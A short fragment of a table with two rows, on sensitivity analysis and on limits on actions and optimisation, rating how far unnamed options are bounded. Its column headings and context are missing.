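| Sensitivity analysis | Bound, if framing has a cap (I) | Bound, if hours have limits (I) | Rough bound (I) | Rough bound (I) | Rough bound (I) | Weak bound, because it grows (I) |
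| Limits on actions and optimisation | Mostly (I) | Mostly (I) | Partly (I) | Partly (I) | Little, if advice is allowed (I) | Little (I) |
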